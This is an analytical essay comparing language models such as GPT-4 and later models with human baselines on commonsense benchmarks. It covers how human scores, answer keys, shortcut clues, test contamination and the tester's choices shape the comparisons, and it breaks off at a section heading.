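GPT-4 was 18 points behind people on average, but four of the nine scores in that average are for translation, and three of those are extremely low. Without the translation scores, people averaged 93.1, GPT-4 83.1 and GPT-3.5 73.2, so GPT-4's gap was about 10 points, half of GPT-3.5's.

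The low translation scores may have more to do with the format than with common sense. Each English sentence has two slightly different translations, one right and one wrong. Random guessing would judge both correctly about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 did so for 21.5% of the French pairs, 20.5% of the German and 19.7% of the Russian. Yet its judgments of single translations were slightly better than chance, so it must often have judged both translations in a pair the same way. In WinoGrande, by contrast, a model is given both options and has to pick the right one.

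When Ismayilzada and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its situational accuracy rose from 21.5% to 42.6% on French but fell from 46.5% to 22.8% on conversation replies. In one case GPT-4 first rejected a reply that made no sense, then accepted it after reasoning that the speaker might be sarcastic.

They also gave GPT-4 the everyday knowledge that the crowd worker had written down. This raised its macro-F1 only from 72.7 to 74.5, or from 72.3 to 76.9 when it reasoned step by step. The gain should have been much larger if GPT-4 failed mainly because it had never learned such facts. Answering may require other knowledge too, as the researchers point out, and a fact that supports the original answer is not always a useful hint about the altered one. Still, the small gain suggests that GPT-4 often had trouble applying knowledge, which more facts from a larger corpus would not necessarily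 fix.

Model size does not explain the results either. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model with 11 billion parameters, averaged 76.4 without translation, higher than GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion. The LLaMA models, which had no instruction tuning, did not consistently improve as size increased from 7 to 33 billion parameters.

For each task, two researchers in the same lab judged 100 samples to produce the human scores, and they could discuss their answers. These human scores may be too high on the stricter measure. If the samples were single candidates drawn at random, most contexts would have had only one candidate to judge instead of three or more. That would explain why people's two scores on conversation replies, 87.0 and 86.9, are nearly identical.

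### Stories designed by psychologists

*INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, compared 147 English-speaking adults with four OpenAI successors to GPT-4 on a test closer to what psychologists use. The models were GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, and o3-mini, which uses extended thinking.

Each item is a very short story with a question and four possible answers. In one story, someone either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the reader has to predict what happens to it. Both versions have the same answer choices and almost the same text, so a model that merely associates "glass" with "broken" will get one version wrong. Some versions include a helpful sentence, such as that the ornament was very fragile, while others include a distraction, such as a reminder to buy a saucepan. The researchers wrote 24 templates without help from a language model,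 and a program filled in names and objects to make 5,760 items. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the exact items in training.

On stories that required one inference, people got about 86% right. GPT-4o was 3.4 points behind, a small but statistically significant difference. The three smaller models were about 9 to 12 points behind on the control versions, and GPT-4o-mini fell another 12 points on the versions that tested the inference.

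The models' performance relative to people varies widely by kind of inference, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage points each model lost or gained relative to people when a story required each kind of inference.

| Inference about | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an object can do | −13 | −25 | −10 | −14 |
| What someone intends | −10 | −19 | −23 | −28 |
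| What someone feels | +13 | +7 | +7 | +15 |

These figures are regression effects, not the models' total distance from people. The paper lists "4.1-mini" twice for intentions, and the order of the list indicates that −28 belongs to o3-mini. The pattern varied by model on the remaining kinds, which concern what things are made of, where they are and what people believe.

Other stories combined two inferences. A reader might have to infer both whether the ornament broke and whether its owner would be upset, with one answer for each of the four combinations. People found these stories much harder. According to the regression, they got 70% right when the story required neither inference and 52% when it required both, while GPT-4o got 82% and 55%. Across all versions, GPT-4o was 3 points ahead of people, mostly because of the control versions, but the difference was not significant. Prunty and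 colleagues suspect that people missed small details in the text, such as whether someone was watching or looking away, and would do better with pictures or video.

The models also answered simple questions about the background knowledge in the stories, such as which objects were fragile. GPT-4o scored lowest of the four on these, at 59%, and o3-mini scored highest, at 77%. Yet GPT-4o was closest to people on the stories themselves. As in CRoW, having the relevant knowledge did not reliably go with drawing the right conclusion from a story.

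### SimpleBench from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.1

Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes a test of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, with six options each. Many are trick questions. In an invented example, a question might call for a long calculation of how many candles are still burning on a cake, but mention halfway through that the cake has fallen into a swimming pool. The prompt asks for the most realistic answer, and the published score is an average over five runs.

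| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.8% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% |
| People (nine participants) | 83.7% |

Guessing gives 16.7%, so GPT-4o did hardly better than chance about a year after GPT-4 had matched people on HellaSwag. This does not mean that HellaSwag was completely misleading, because SimpleBench was designed to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time, which partly explains the wide initial gap. HellaSwag had been designed in much the same way to be hard for BERT.

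The gap then closed in about two years. The earlier SimpleBench leaderboard suggests that newer or larger models did not always score higher. GPT-4.1 scored 27.0% and GPT-4.5 scored 34.5%, both below o1-preview, an older model with extended thinking. Extended thinking alone did not ensure a high score either, since the small models o1-mini and o3-mini also have it but scored 18.1% and 22.8%.

In June 2026 Doroshenko, who tracks leaderboards in a newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had 79.6%. The introduction on SimpleBench still lists Fable's 81.9% as the best score and describes people as unbeaten, but Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, lists higher scores as of September 8: Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, GPT-6 Astra 83.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4%.

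The human average is reported to a decimal place, but it is much less certain than that because it comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5 points. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points and Claude Fable 5's earlier deficit of 1.8 are both within that margin. The best models have therefore been about level with these nine people since June 2026, and there is no longer any evidence on this test that people are better.

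### The best models of late 2026

The comparisons with people on the other tests are older. The scores on WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA and CRoW are for the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the models tested on INTUIT date from 2024 and early 2025. People were ahead of those models but may no longer be ahead of current ones, since model scores on SimpleBench have since risen from 25% to 87%.

Newer tests of easy tasks are designed to expose mistakes that an average score hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. The prompts come in groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they solved all four prompts on every repeat in 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. The best of the five was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google DeepMind's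 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

This is the same idea as situational accuracy in CRoW, where GPT-4 scored 45%, though the tasks are too different to compare the two numbers. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It also tests little common sense, narrowly defined. Only 16 of the prompts are in its category for commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception.

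Models also struggle with everyday inference from pictures. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test, developed with the data company Scale AI, of what people grasp from a scene without being told. The examples Elorian discusses are ones that leading models missed, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but the questions are ordinary. In one, models see a picture of a long library shelf with gaps between the books and must say whether two more would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space.

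## What counts as human performance?

GPT-4 fell short of the human score of 94.0% on WinoGrande, but that score comes from a majority vote among three people, not from an average person. The human scores on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA also come from votes. GPT-4 would compare better with individuals. On some questions, people disagree about what common sense is, and on others most people get the answer wrong.

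### Three scores based on votes

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues had five crowd workers answer each question and took the majority's choice as the human answer. They did this for 200 questions based on WikiHow and 200 based on video captions. The majority was right on 96.5% of the WikiHow questions and 94.0% of the others. WikiHow questions make up about 65% of the test, so the overall score is

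$$0.65 \times 96.5 + 0.35 \times 94.0 = 95.6$$

The human score for a test of 10,000 questions comes from 400 of them, so its margin of error is about 2 points.

Sakaguchi and colleagues measured human performance on WinoGrande by the majority answer of three crowd workers. For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues picked 100 questions at random and collected five answers to each from workers who had not written any questions and did not have to pass a qualification test. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is as large as GPT-4's shortfall from human performance on that test.

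A majority is usually right more often than its members, because one person's slip is outvoted by the others. Suppose that three people each answer 85% of two-option questions correctly and that their mistakes are independent. The vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939$$

If three people each score 85%, their majority vote would score 93.9%, almost exactly the human figure for WinoGrande. The last column of the table gives the individual score that would produce each published figure through voting, assuming the right answer needs more than half of the votes.

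| | Voters per question | Published human score | Individual score, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5 | 95.6% | 82% |
| WinoGrande | 3 | 94.0% | 85% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 88.9% | 74% |

People's mistakes are not independent, since a confusing question confuses most of those who read it. If the three workers always made the same mistakes, voting would not raise their score. The average worker on WinoGrande therefore probably scored between 85% and 94%. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, which is inside that range, so it may or may not have beaten the average worker. By contrast, the scores for SimpleBench's nine participants and for the Chinese students are averages of individual scores.

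The researchers also selected questions that people could answer. When Zellers and colleagues first tested their video-caption questions, people got only 60% right. The researchers then replaced false endings over several rounds and kept only the questions on which workers agreed most, which raised the human score to 94%. WinoGrande's questions had already passed a check by three other workers. Talmor and colleagues were less strict and dropped a question only if both of its checkers failed to answer it correctly. This may be one reason people score lowest on CommonsenseQA.

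Dropping questions that most people get wrong is reasonable, because they are poor tests of everyday knowledge. But HellaSwag and WinoGrande also filtered out items that were easy for the models of 2018 and 2019. The original gap between people and models was wide partly because the researchers had selected items that were easy for people and hard for models.

Measured human accuracy depends on who is tested and how, even when the questions stay the same. On the original Winograd schemas, Bender measured human accuracy at 92.1% in 2015, while Sakaguchi and colleagues got 96.5% from their own crowd workers. A model that scored 94% would exceed human accuracy only by Bender's figure.

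### Disputed answer keys

A human score also depends on the answer key, which comes from people. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta and colleagues (2024) had people rate how plausible every answer was for 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA.

| Average plausibility rating | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
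| Answer in the key | 3.86 | 4.23 |
| Highest-rated answer | 3.98 | 4.33 |
| Second-highest answer | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The first two rows would be identical if the key always contained the most plausible answer. They differ slightly on average because on some questions people preferred an answer marked wrong in the key. The best answer's lead over the runner-up also varied widely, with an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so on some questions people found two answers about equally good. A sensible person can lose points on such questions, while a model can gain points by learning the habits of the people who wrote the key.

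*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports that human labels in commonsense benchmarks are often noisy. It cites a 2024 "noise audit" of these labels by Kejriwal and colleagues, as well as audits in which independent annotators often disagreed about the right answer and in which relabeling contradicted up to a quarter of the original labels. If anything like a quarter of a test's answer key were in doubt, a difference of a few points between people and a model would mean very little.

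### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues argue, more radically, that common sense often has no correct answers, only beliefs that members of a community share and know that they share. So they measure how well each person or model agrees with other people, rather than scoring answers against a key.

In their data, 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, rated 4,407 short English statements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The statements came from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, the databases ConceptNet and ATOMIC, and people who wrote them for an earlier study. They range from "A ball is round" to "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose." Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement received about 23 ratings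 on average. The researchers then asked 35 language models the same two questions about every statement.

Consensus is the share of statements on which a person's or model's own opinion matches that of the human majority. Awareness is the share on which their guess about other people matches the majority's actual opinion. The final score, which the researchers call commonsensicality, is

$$\text{commonsensicality} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

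One of the statements was "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Twelve of its 21 raters agreed, so the majority opinion is "agree". Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, disagreed but predicted that most people would agree. This counted against its consensus and in favor of its awareness. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 matched the majority on 78.0% of all statements and predicted it on 83.3%, which gives

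$$\sqrt{0.780 \times 0.833} = 0.806$$

or 80.6%. The square root of the product, known as the geometric mean, is lower than the ordinary average when the two parts differ. A model cannot fully make up for odd opinions by being good at predicting everyone else's.

| | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 (0125, January 2024) | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.4% |
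| GPT-4 (0409, April 2024) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Flan-T5-XXL (2022) | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B (2024) | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| Median person | – | – | 79.4% |

Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of the people. Those comparisons used only the 50 statements that each person had rated.

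GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 is at most 3.8 points here, and all of it comes from awareness, since GPT-4's own opinions matched the majority's slightly less often than GPT-3.5's did. GPT-5, a much more capable model, agreed with people less than either. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is larger on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science and common sense with an answer key, where the April version of GPT-4 scored 97.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 83.8%. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant relationship between popularity and commonsensicality across the 24 models rated on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

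Some answers suggest that a capable model might disagree with ordinary people because it interprets a statement differently. When the researchers let GPT-4o explain its answers, it rejected the statement that people open a window when they feel hot in one sampled answer, because some people use a fan or air conditioning instead. The model evidently had the everyday knowledge, but it treated the statement as a claim about everyone, while most people would read it as a claim about what people commonly do.

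Larger models tended to score higher. Among 23 models from six families, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a score 8.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). The pattern did not hold in every family. Meta's LLaMA-2 models scored 75.0% with 7 billion parameters, 46.5% with 13 billion and 63.5% with 70 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that differences in training data are the reason, and suggest that the amount and quality of text may also explain why scores vary so widely among models of about 7 billion parameters. But they note that Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, probably learned from orders of magnitude less text than today's models. It scored about the same as the better GPT-4 model, so more text was evidently not necessary for a high score on this measure.

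### Who sets the majority?

The comparison may favor people because they help set the majority they are judged against. If 11 people agree with a statement and 10 disagree, each of the 11 has helped make "agree" the right answer, while the models had no vote. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by adding each model's own vote to the human ones. GPT-3.5 rose from 76.8% to 78.1%, and the two versions of GPT-4 rose to 79.7% and 81.8%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but if the human median stayed the same, the January version of GPT-4 would now be just above it, leaving 24 models below the median instead of 25.

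Adding one vote does not resolve the broader objection that a model loses points whenever it disagrees with the crowd, even if it has good reasons. Raters classed 2,805 of the statements as opinions and only 1,602 as facts. Someone can disagree with most American crowd workers about abortion or charter schools and still have common sense. Almost all the models scored significantly higher when only facts, or only statements about the physical world, counted. The finding that most models score below the median person therefore partly reflects their answers on politics and aphorisms, and is weaker evidence of whether they know that dropped glasses break.

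Nguyen and colleagues also tried treating each model as a whole population. If a model gave a 90% probability of agreeing with a statement, they counted this as 90% of an imaginary group agreeing. They then scored the statements instead of the respondents. A statement's consensus is

$$2 \times |d - 0.5|$$

where *d* is the share of people who agree with it. This is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone is on the same side. Its awareness is the share who correctly predict the majority opinion. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree, which gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a combined score of 83%. GPT-3.5's imaginary population agreed even more strongly, at 95%, but only 40% of it expected others to agree, so the statement scored just 60%.

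Across all the statements, scores from the best model's population had a correlation of 0.43 with people's scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-4o. Two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of only 0.60 with each other. Part of the gap between 0.60 and 1 must be due to chance, since each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement. The rest is real disagreement among people, which a single figure for "human performance" doesn't show.

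### Human mistakes

Even when a question has a correct answer, an answer that agrees with most people's can be wrong. Suppose a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack, and we know it contains an ace. Most people conclude that it also contains a queen. But the hand could consist of an ace, a king and a jack, so we can't tell whether there is a queen.

In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) gave OpenAI's models 61 problems on logic, probability and choices. Many were versions of problems that people had got wrong in experiments, but the set also included problems that people usually get right. The researchers wanted to test a theory, developed by Koralus and others, that good and bad everyday reasoning work in the same way. According to the theory, people treat the first sentence of the card puzzle as a question (is this the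 ace-and-queen hand or the king-and-jack hand?) and the second as the answer to it. The same shortcut gives the right result when the first sentence is "If there is an ace, there is a king." A model that learns this shortcut from correct reasoning should therefore learn the mistakes as well.

When asked what, if anything, follows, the models made the predicted human mistake on 18% (GPT-3), 33% (GPT-3.5) and 34% (GPT-4) of the problems. These are the paper's labels, but its "GPT-3" is text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, so the rise from 18% to 33% was between two models of the same generation. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of problems and assumes that no answer counted as both correct and a human-like mistake.

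| | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 29 | 39 |
| Human-like mistake | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Other mistake | 16 | 12 | 1 |

GPT-4 gave the most correct answers and also made the most human-like mistakes. Mistakes that people do not typically make nearly disappeared. GPT-4 improved on text-davinci-003 by 5 problems out of 61 when answers were scored by logic, but the improvement would be much larger if they were scored by resemblance to people's answers.

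The rise in human-like mistakes depended on how the researchers asked. When they named the conclusion and asked whether it followed, the models accepted the fallacy in 18%, 23% and 20% of cases, and none of these differences was significant. With the same kind of question, GPT-4 accepted 72% of correct conclusions, up from 48% for text-davinci-003. The study had no human participants. Some of the answers it treated as human came from earlier experiments, and others were only predictions of the theory. The researchers had also reworded some problems so that the models could not just recall them.

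### The dispute over simple sentences

Researchers have used different human baselines to reach opposite conclusions about the same questions. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models and 400 people about short texts made of common words. For example, they gave the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. They asked each question three times to see whether the answers were stable.

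Taken together, the models did no better than chance, while people answered about 90% of the questions correctly and rarely changed their answers. The models' scores varied widely, with GPT-4 getting 83% right and some others scoring below chance. Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that only the best model should count, and replied that it should then be compared with the best people, 51 of the 400, who made no mistakes. That comparison is a fair test of whether GPT-4 had reached the limit of human ability, but it does not show that GPT-4 was worse than a typical person, since the other 349 people made mistakes too.

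Rakshit and colleagues, who had used these same questions in their experiment with puzzles about kissing and avoiding, argued in reply that Dentella and colleagues overestimated people and underestimated the models. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reported in their preprint, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, that GPT-4 scored 81% on one-word answers and Falcon-180B, an open model, scored 76%. Both models did better than people who read each text only once and worse than people who could reread it.

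Their other criticisms concern the answer key. In 40% of the puzzles, the question is about an action that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice and Cleo, was Mary kissed? The correct answer is no according to the key, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing Mary. But commonsense inference means working out what a text leaves unsaid, and it is reasonable to infer that a kiss was returned. People gave more "wrong" answers to these questions in both studies, as did Google's Bard and Gemini models.

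Goldberg and colleagues also rechecked the original study's marking of the models' longer answers, and judged 25% of the marks too harsh or mistaken. In one case, a Llama 2 model answered "No", as the key required, but got no credit. Its explanation had confused who kissed whom. The researchers found that this model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every question. This suggests that the model had the relevant information, but the wrong answers it gave when asked still count as errors.

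They raised the same problem about seven unusual sentences that Dentella and colleagues had used to illustrate failings in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Linguists reject "More people have been to Russia than I have" because it compares a number of people with a single person. The 120 participants mostly found it acceptable, as the two models had. Participants agreed with the models on five of the seven sentences and disagreed with the official answer on six.

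Whether GPT-4 understands such sentences as well as people do depends on whether people may look back at the text, as GPT-4 can. This no longer matters for later models. Goldberg and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, a model with extended thinking, matched the answer key on every puzzle, including those about kissing.

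## Do the test scores measure common sense?

A model can match people on a benchmark without having common sense. The wording of the options may reveal the right answer, the questions may have been in the training text, or the tester may have chosen a prompt and a scoring formula that happen to suit the model. Researchers have looked for all three problems in the standard tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which OpenAI used to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

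### Answering without the question

Researchers can check whether the answer options contain clues to the correct answer by hiding the question. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues tested DeepMind's Gopher and five smaller models this way in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They gave each model only the answer options and counted the most probable option as its choice. For WinoGrande, they gave it the sentence only from the blank onwards. The resulting score is called an answer-only baseline. If the options contain no clues, it should be close to the score from guessing, which is 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande.

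| Parameters | HellaSwag, answer only | HellaSwag, full question | WinoGrande, answer only | WinoGrande, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| 117 million | 29.2% | 33.5% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| 417 million | 35.6% | 44.1% | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 49.7% | 58.1% |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4% | 69.5% | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| 280 billion | 57.0% | 79.1% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

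The HellaSwag score rose by 51 points from the smallest model to the largest. But the answer-only score rose by 31 points, so larger models also got much better at picking the right ending without seeing the passage. Seeing the passage added 2 points for the smallest model and 22 for the largest. On WinoGrande, the answer-only score stayed near 50% at every size, so almost all of the improvement came from using the rest of the sentence.

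The other two tests in the study differed in the same way. On PIQA, Gopher scored 73.2% without being shown the goal and only 80.5% with it. On Social IQa, it scored 36.3% without the story, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and 50.2% with it.

A model that sees only the answer choices may score well by using everyday knowledge rather than clues in the wording. For example, one of HellaSwag's wrong endings is an instruction to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. This is bad advice in any context, so a model that finds it improbable may well know something about driving, but it has not inferred anything from the passage.

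Many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are simply badly written, however. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, label all 10,042 public questions. It judged the right ending to be nonsense in 1.5% of them and at least one wrong ending to be nonsense in 84.5%. Each question has three wrong endings, which makes the second figure look worse than it is. If each wrong ending has the same chance *p* of being nonsense, independently of the others, then

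$$1 - (1 - p)^3 = 0.845$$

and *p* is about 46%. That is still thirty times the rate for right endings. Grammar affected scores too. In a later version of the paper, Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, got 62% of all questions right, but only 52% of those in which the right ending contained a grammatical error or a typo.

Chizhov and colleagues also tested ten open models with the passages removed. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same, and replacing the passages with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect. They concluded that the passage was not decisive in about 68% of cases.

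That conclusion goes too far, because a model can use the passage to reach an answer it could also have guessed. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, picked the right ending both with and without the passage on 64% of the questions, which doesn't show how it chose when it had the passage. On another 23% it was right only with the passage, and on 1% only without it, so the passage clearly helped. The mistakes are better evidence for the researchers' view. With the passage, OLMo 2 got about 13% of the questions wrong, and in most of those cases it picked the same wrong ending as it did without the passage.

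### Winograd schemas with the nouns removed

Winograd schemas were supposed to prevent such shortcuts, since changing one word changes the answer. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Back to Square One* by deleting the two things the pronoun could refer to. The sentence about the trophy and the suitcase became "doesn't fit into because it is too large." The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, and it got credit only if it answered both versions of a sentence correctly. Random guessing would do this 25% of the time.

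RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model trained further on WinoGrande, solved 40% of the mutilated pairs from the original Winograd Schema Challenge and 31% of those from WinoGrande. WinoGrande therefore contains fewer unintended clues to the answers, probably because of its AFLite filter.

Some of the original schemas can be solved by association. In one, a man with two broken ankles is walking on crutches, and "they" will be unnecessary in a month or so. People call crutches unnecessary far more often than ankles. Annotators for *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable in this way. They did not flag the trophy sentence, but RoBERTa solved it even without the nouns. Elazar and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had memorized it, since it is the best-known example in the field.

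RoBERTa got 89.7% of the original sentences right, but it got both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs. It made 28 mistakes and failed 28 of the 136 pairs, so every failed pair contained exactly one mistake. In each of those pairs it gave the same answer to both sentences, as if the changed word made no difference. On WinoGrande, it got 71.5% of the paired sentences and 58.5% of the pairs right. Its sentence score was 78.3% when sentences without a partner were included, which suggests that the unpaired sentences are easier.

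Elazar and colleagues then tested six models that had not trained on WinoGrande, using a slightly different format. The best of them solved 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance. A model can score below chance on pairs if it always prefers the same word, because it gets only one sentence in each pair right. The researchers concluded that most of the progress on Winograd schemas had come from training on similar questions, not from pretraining. That was a reasonable conclusion about models from 2018 and 2019, but Gopher scored 71.1% on WinoGrande without training on such questions, so larger models seem to have learned something useful from ordinary text.

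### A forecast based on model size

DeepMind trained all six of its models on the same text, so the table above also shows how scores change with model size when the text stays the same. From 7.1 to 280 billion parameters, the score rose by 9.6 points on HellaSwag and 6.5 on WinoGrande. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it rose by 9.8 and 5.9 points. GPT-4 scored near the top of the scale, where points are harder to gain, but gains of this size evidently do not require a larger corpus.

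Li, Kuncoro and colleagues also used the six models to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people. They fitted a straight line to the scores, with the logarithm of the number of parameters on the horizontal axis. For WinoGrande, the scores in the table give roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = 5.9 + 5.74 \log_{10} N$$

where accuracy is in percent and *N* is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size is worth less than 6 points. To reach the human score of 94%, *N* would have to be about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 2,000 trillion. The researchers' estimates were 1.4 trillion parameters for HellaSwag, 102 trillion for PIQA, more than 2,000 trillion for WinoGrande and more than 10<sup>18</sup> for Social IQa. They concluded that training ever-larger models might not produce human-level scores in the near future.

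Later models did much better than the line predicts. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 80.2% on WinoGrande, according to figures quoted in *WinoWhat*. That is 9 points higher than Gopher, a model four times its size. According to the line, a model would need about 9 trillion parameters to reach that score. GPT-4 nearly matched people on HellaSwag in 2023, less than two years after the forecast. The forecast covered only the effect of increasing model size, and developers also changed a good deal else.

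### The tester's choices

The prompt and the scoring formula affect scores much more on some tests than on others. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues compared the best and worst reasonable settings for their 7-billion-parameter model, because Gopher was too slow for so many runs.

| | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings | 70.5% | 78.7% | 48.5% | 62.0% |
| Worst settings | 50.8% | 62.5% | 43.9% | 59.7% |
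| Difference in points | 19.7 | 16.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With the worst settings, this model scored lower on HellaSwag than the 56.7% that a model one fifth its size scored with the standard settings. The scoring formula made the most difference. The formula that usually gave the highest scores, the average log-probability per token, also gives full credit for endings that are probable without the passage. The researchers therefore recommend either reporting the answer-only baseline alongside the score or using a formula that subtracts the ending's probability without the passage.

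The way a model is tested can make it look as if it has gained common sense. In earlier work by other researchers, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, scored 41.1% on Social IQa and 47.5% when it received relevant everyday facts from a program called COMET. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues got most of that gain without any added facts, raising GPT-2's score to 46.7% just by changing how they tested it. Giving their own models COMET's facts changed scores by less than a point.

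Solved examples in the prompt can also raise a score by showing a model what kind of answer to give. With 64 examples, Gopher gained 7.3 points on Social IQa but only 0.2 on HellaSwag. The researchers attribute this to Social IQa's less natural wording, which was harder for Gopher to predict than the text of the other tests.

The scoring method can also change the results of larger models. Chizhov and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 84% on HellaSwag when judged by the probabilities it assigned to the endings, and 92% when it could see all four endings and reply with a number. OLMo 2, which is the same size, scored 87% and 86%, so it did better than Qwen 2.5 under the first method and worse under the second.

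### Test questions in the training text

The usual way to detect contamination is to search the training text for long strings that also occur in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for matching sequences of 13 words. For GPT-4, it searched for three random 50-character strings from each question. Only someone with access to the corpus can do this, and the search can miss a reworded question.

A larger corpus is more likely to contain any given question. If a corpus contains *m* copies of a question on average, and copies turn up independently, the chance of at least one is

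$$1 - e^{-m}$$

If *m* is 0.1, the chance is about 10%. In a corpus ten times as large, drawn from the same sources, *m* is 1 and the chance is 63%. The larger corpus will also contain more duplicates, and research cited in *WinoWhat* found that models memorize a text more often if it is repeated and if the model is large. Developers can reduce the problem by removing matching documents before training, as DeepMind did for Gopher.

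Real training corpora differ widely in how many test questions they contain. About 30% of the original Winograd schemas are in the Pile, a public corpus, and 58% are in RedPajama, a newer and larger one. GPT-3's training text also included some of them. WinoGrande's questions appear much less often. *WinoWhat* found none of the 1,267 public ones in the Pile and 22 in RedPajama, all in academic papers.

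OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 includes checks for whether the model had seen the test questions in training. In a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande questions, about 0.9% matched the training text. Even if GPT-4 answered all of these correctly only because it had seen them, they would account for less than one point of its 5.9-point gain over GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not search the training text for its HellaSwag questions because it used a private set. It reports that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on that set and 95.6% on the public questions, which OpenAI had kept out of training. The similar scores make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized either set.

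Excluding a test's questions from the training data does not exclude the texts they came from. About two thirds of HellaSwag came from WikiHow, so training on WikiHow may expose a model to many of the right endings, including those of the private questions. A string search of the training text could have detected such overlap, but OpenAI did not run one for HellaSwag.

### Repaired tests

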